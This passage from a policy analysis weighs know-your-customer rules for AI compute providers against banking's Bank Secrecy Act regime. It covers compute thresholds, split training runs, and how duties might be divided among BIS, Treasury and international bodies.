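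Other governments may eventually hold some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia agreed to share those figures, BIS could compare them with its own export records.

Compute thresholds also go out of date much faster than the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash. Egan and Heim expected the amount of computing used for training to double every six to 12 months. At that rate, if a training run uses one-tenth of the threshold amount, its successors would reach the threshold in about 20 to 40 months.

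This difference favors having one agency set the threshold. If three agencies each updated their own, their records would soon be hard to combine. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that BIS set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. But frequent changes can leave companies unsure of their duties. BIS issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them, and formally removed them only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster says that in the meantime it was unclear which parts still applied.

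### Is banking the right comparison?

KYC's record in banking is less settled than supporters of KYC for compute sometimes suggest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the idea "a natural extension of its success in finance". Many investigators use BSA reports, but the government cannot say how often the reports lead to convictions, and TIGTA found that the IRS's examinations had little effect on compliance. The duties may be worth copying, but that does not justify copying the way American agencies enforce them.

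Cost is a common objection. Financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Heim and Egan reply that banks must check every customer, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect only a few. Their reply is convincing for the original threshold but less so for a register that can catch split runs, because providers would have to identify many more customers.

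A deeper problem is that money laundering is a crime and training a large model is not. A bank that reports a suspicious payment has at least a rough idea of the offense it might involve. A cloud company may know exactly who its customer is but not whether the customer's model will be dangerous. Allison and Triolo doubted that officials could judge the risks from the information providers collected. KYC may therefore be better suited to enforcing export controls, where the customer's identity can make the transaction illegal, than to judging whether a well-known American developer's model is safe.

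New training methods may also weaken the comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens splitting a run among providers to structuring cash deposits, and warns that advances in distributed training could make large runs hard to detect within a decade. Some projects aim to train models on volunteers' chips with nobody in charge, which would leave no single customer to identify. Kryś and colleagues take this risk seriously but expect companies with vast numbers of chips to stay ahead, since they can adopt the same methods. KYC would then remain useful for the most advanced models even if smaller developers learned to avoid it.

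### One agency or several?

Recent proposals are mostly about how to detect large training runs and how countries should cooperate, and less about how one country should divide the work among its agencies. Egan and Heim's 2023 plan for a single Commerce Department unit remains unusually specific. They name FinCEN as the enforcer in the banking system but leave out the agencies that do nearly all the examining, so their plan differs more from American bank supervision than their comparison suggests.

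*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that either governments or an international body impose the KYC duties. Regulators would inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. That is a full examination program, so who carries it out would matter as much as it does for banks.

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits in an international approach to compute providers. One factor it considers is whether companies can move to countries with weaker rules. The paper's finding supports common standards, but national agencies would probably still do the inspections, as they do under international rules on money laundering.

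Allison and Triolo suggested a different division of reporting duties in 2024. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would only confirm that their customers had reported. This could reduce foreign objections to American companies passing on customers' secrets, and it would give governments two sources for each run. But if a run were split between cloud companies, one that saw only 40 percent of it might have no reason to ask whether the developer had reported it.

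The Trump administration has divided the work differently again. BIS enforces the November rule but credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. Under the BSA, the agency that writes the rules leaves most examinations to others and has often been slow to learn what they find. Under the November rule, the separation could instead hinder the enforcer, if BIS discovers problems that only the Treasury and the White House can agree to fix.

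The BSA's history also suggests that sharing records and sharing enforcement are separate choices, so several agencies could punish compute providers while using a single register. But a single register would not by itself give every agency access. FinCEN already keeps BSA reports in one place, and FINRA still spent more than a decade trying to get direct access to them. Congress could avoid that delay for compute if the law creating the register named the agencies entitled to use it.
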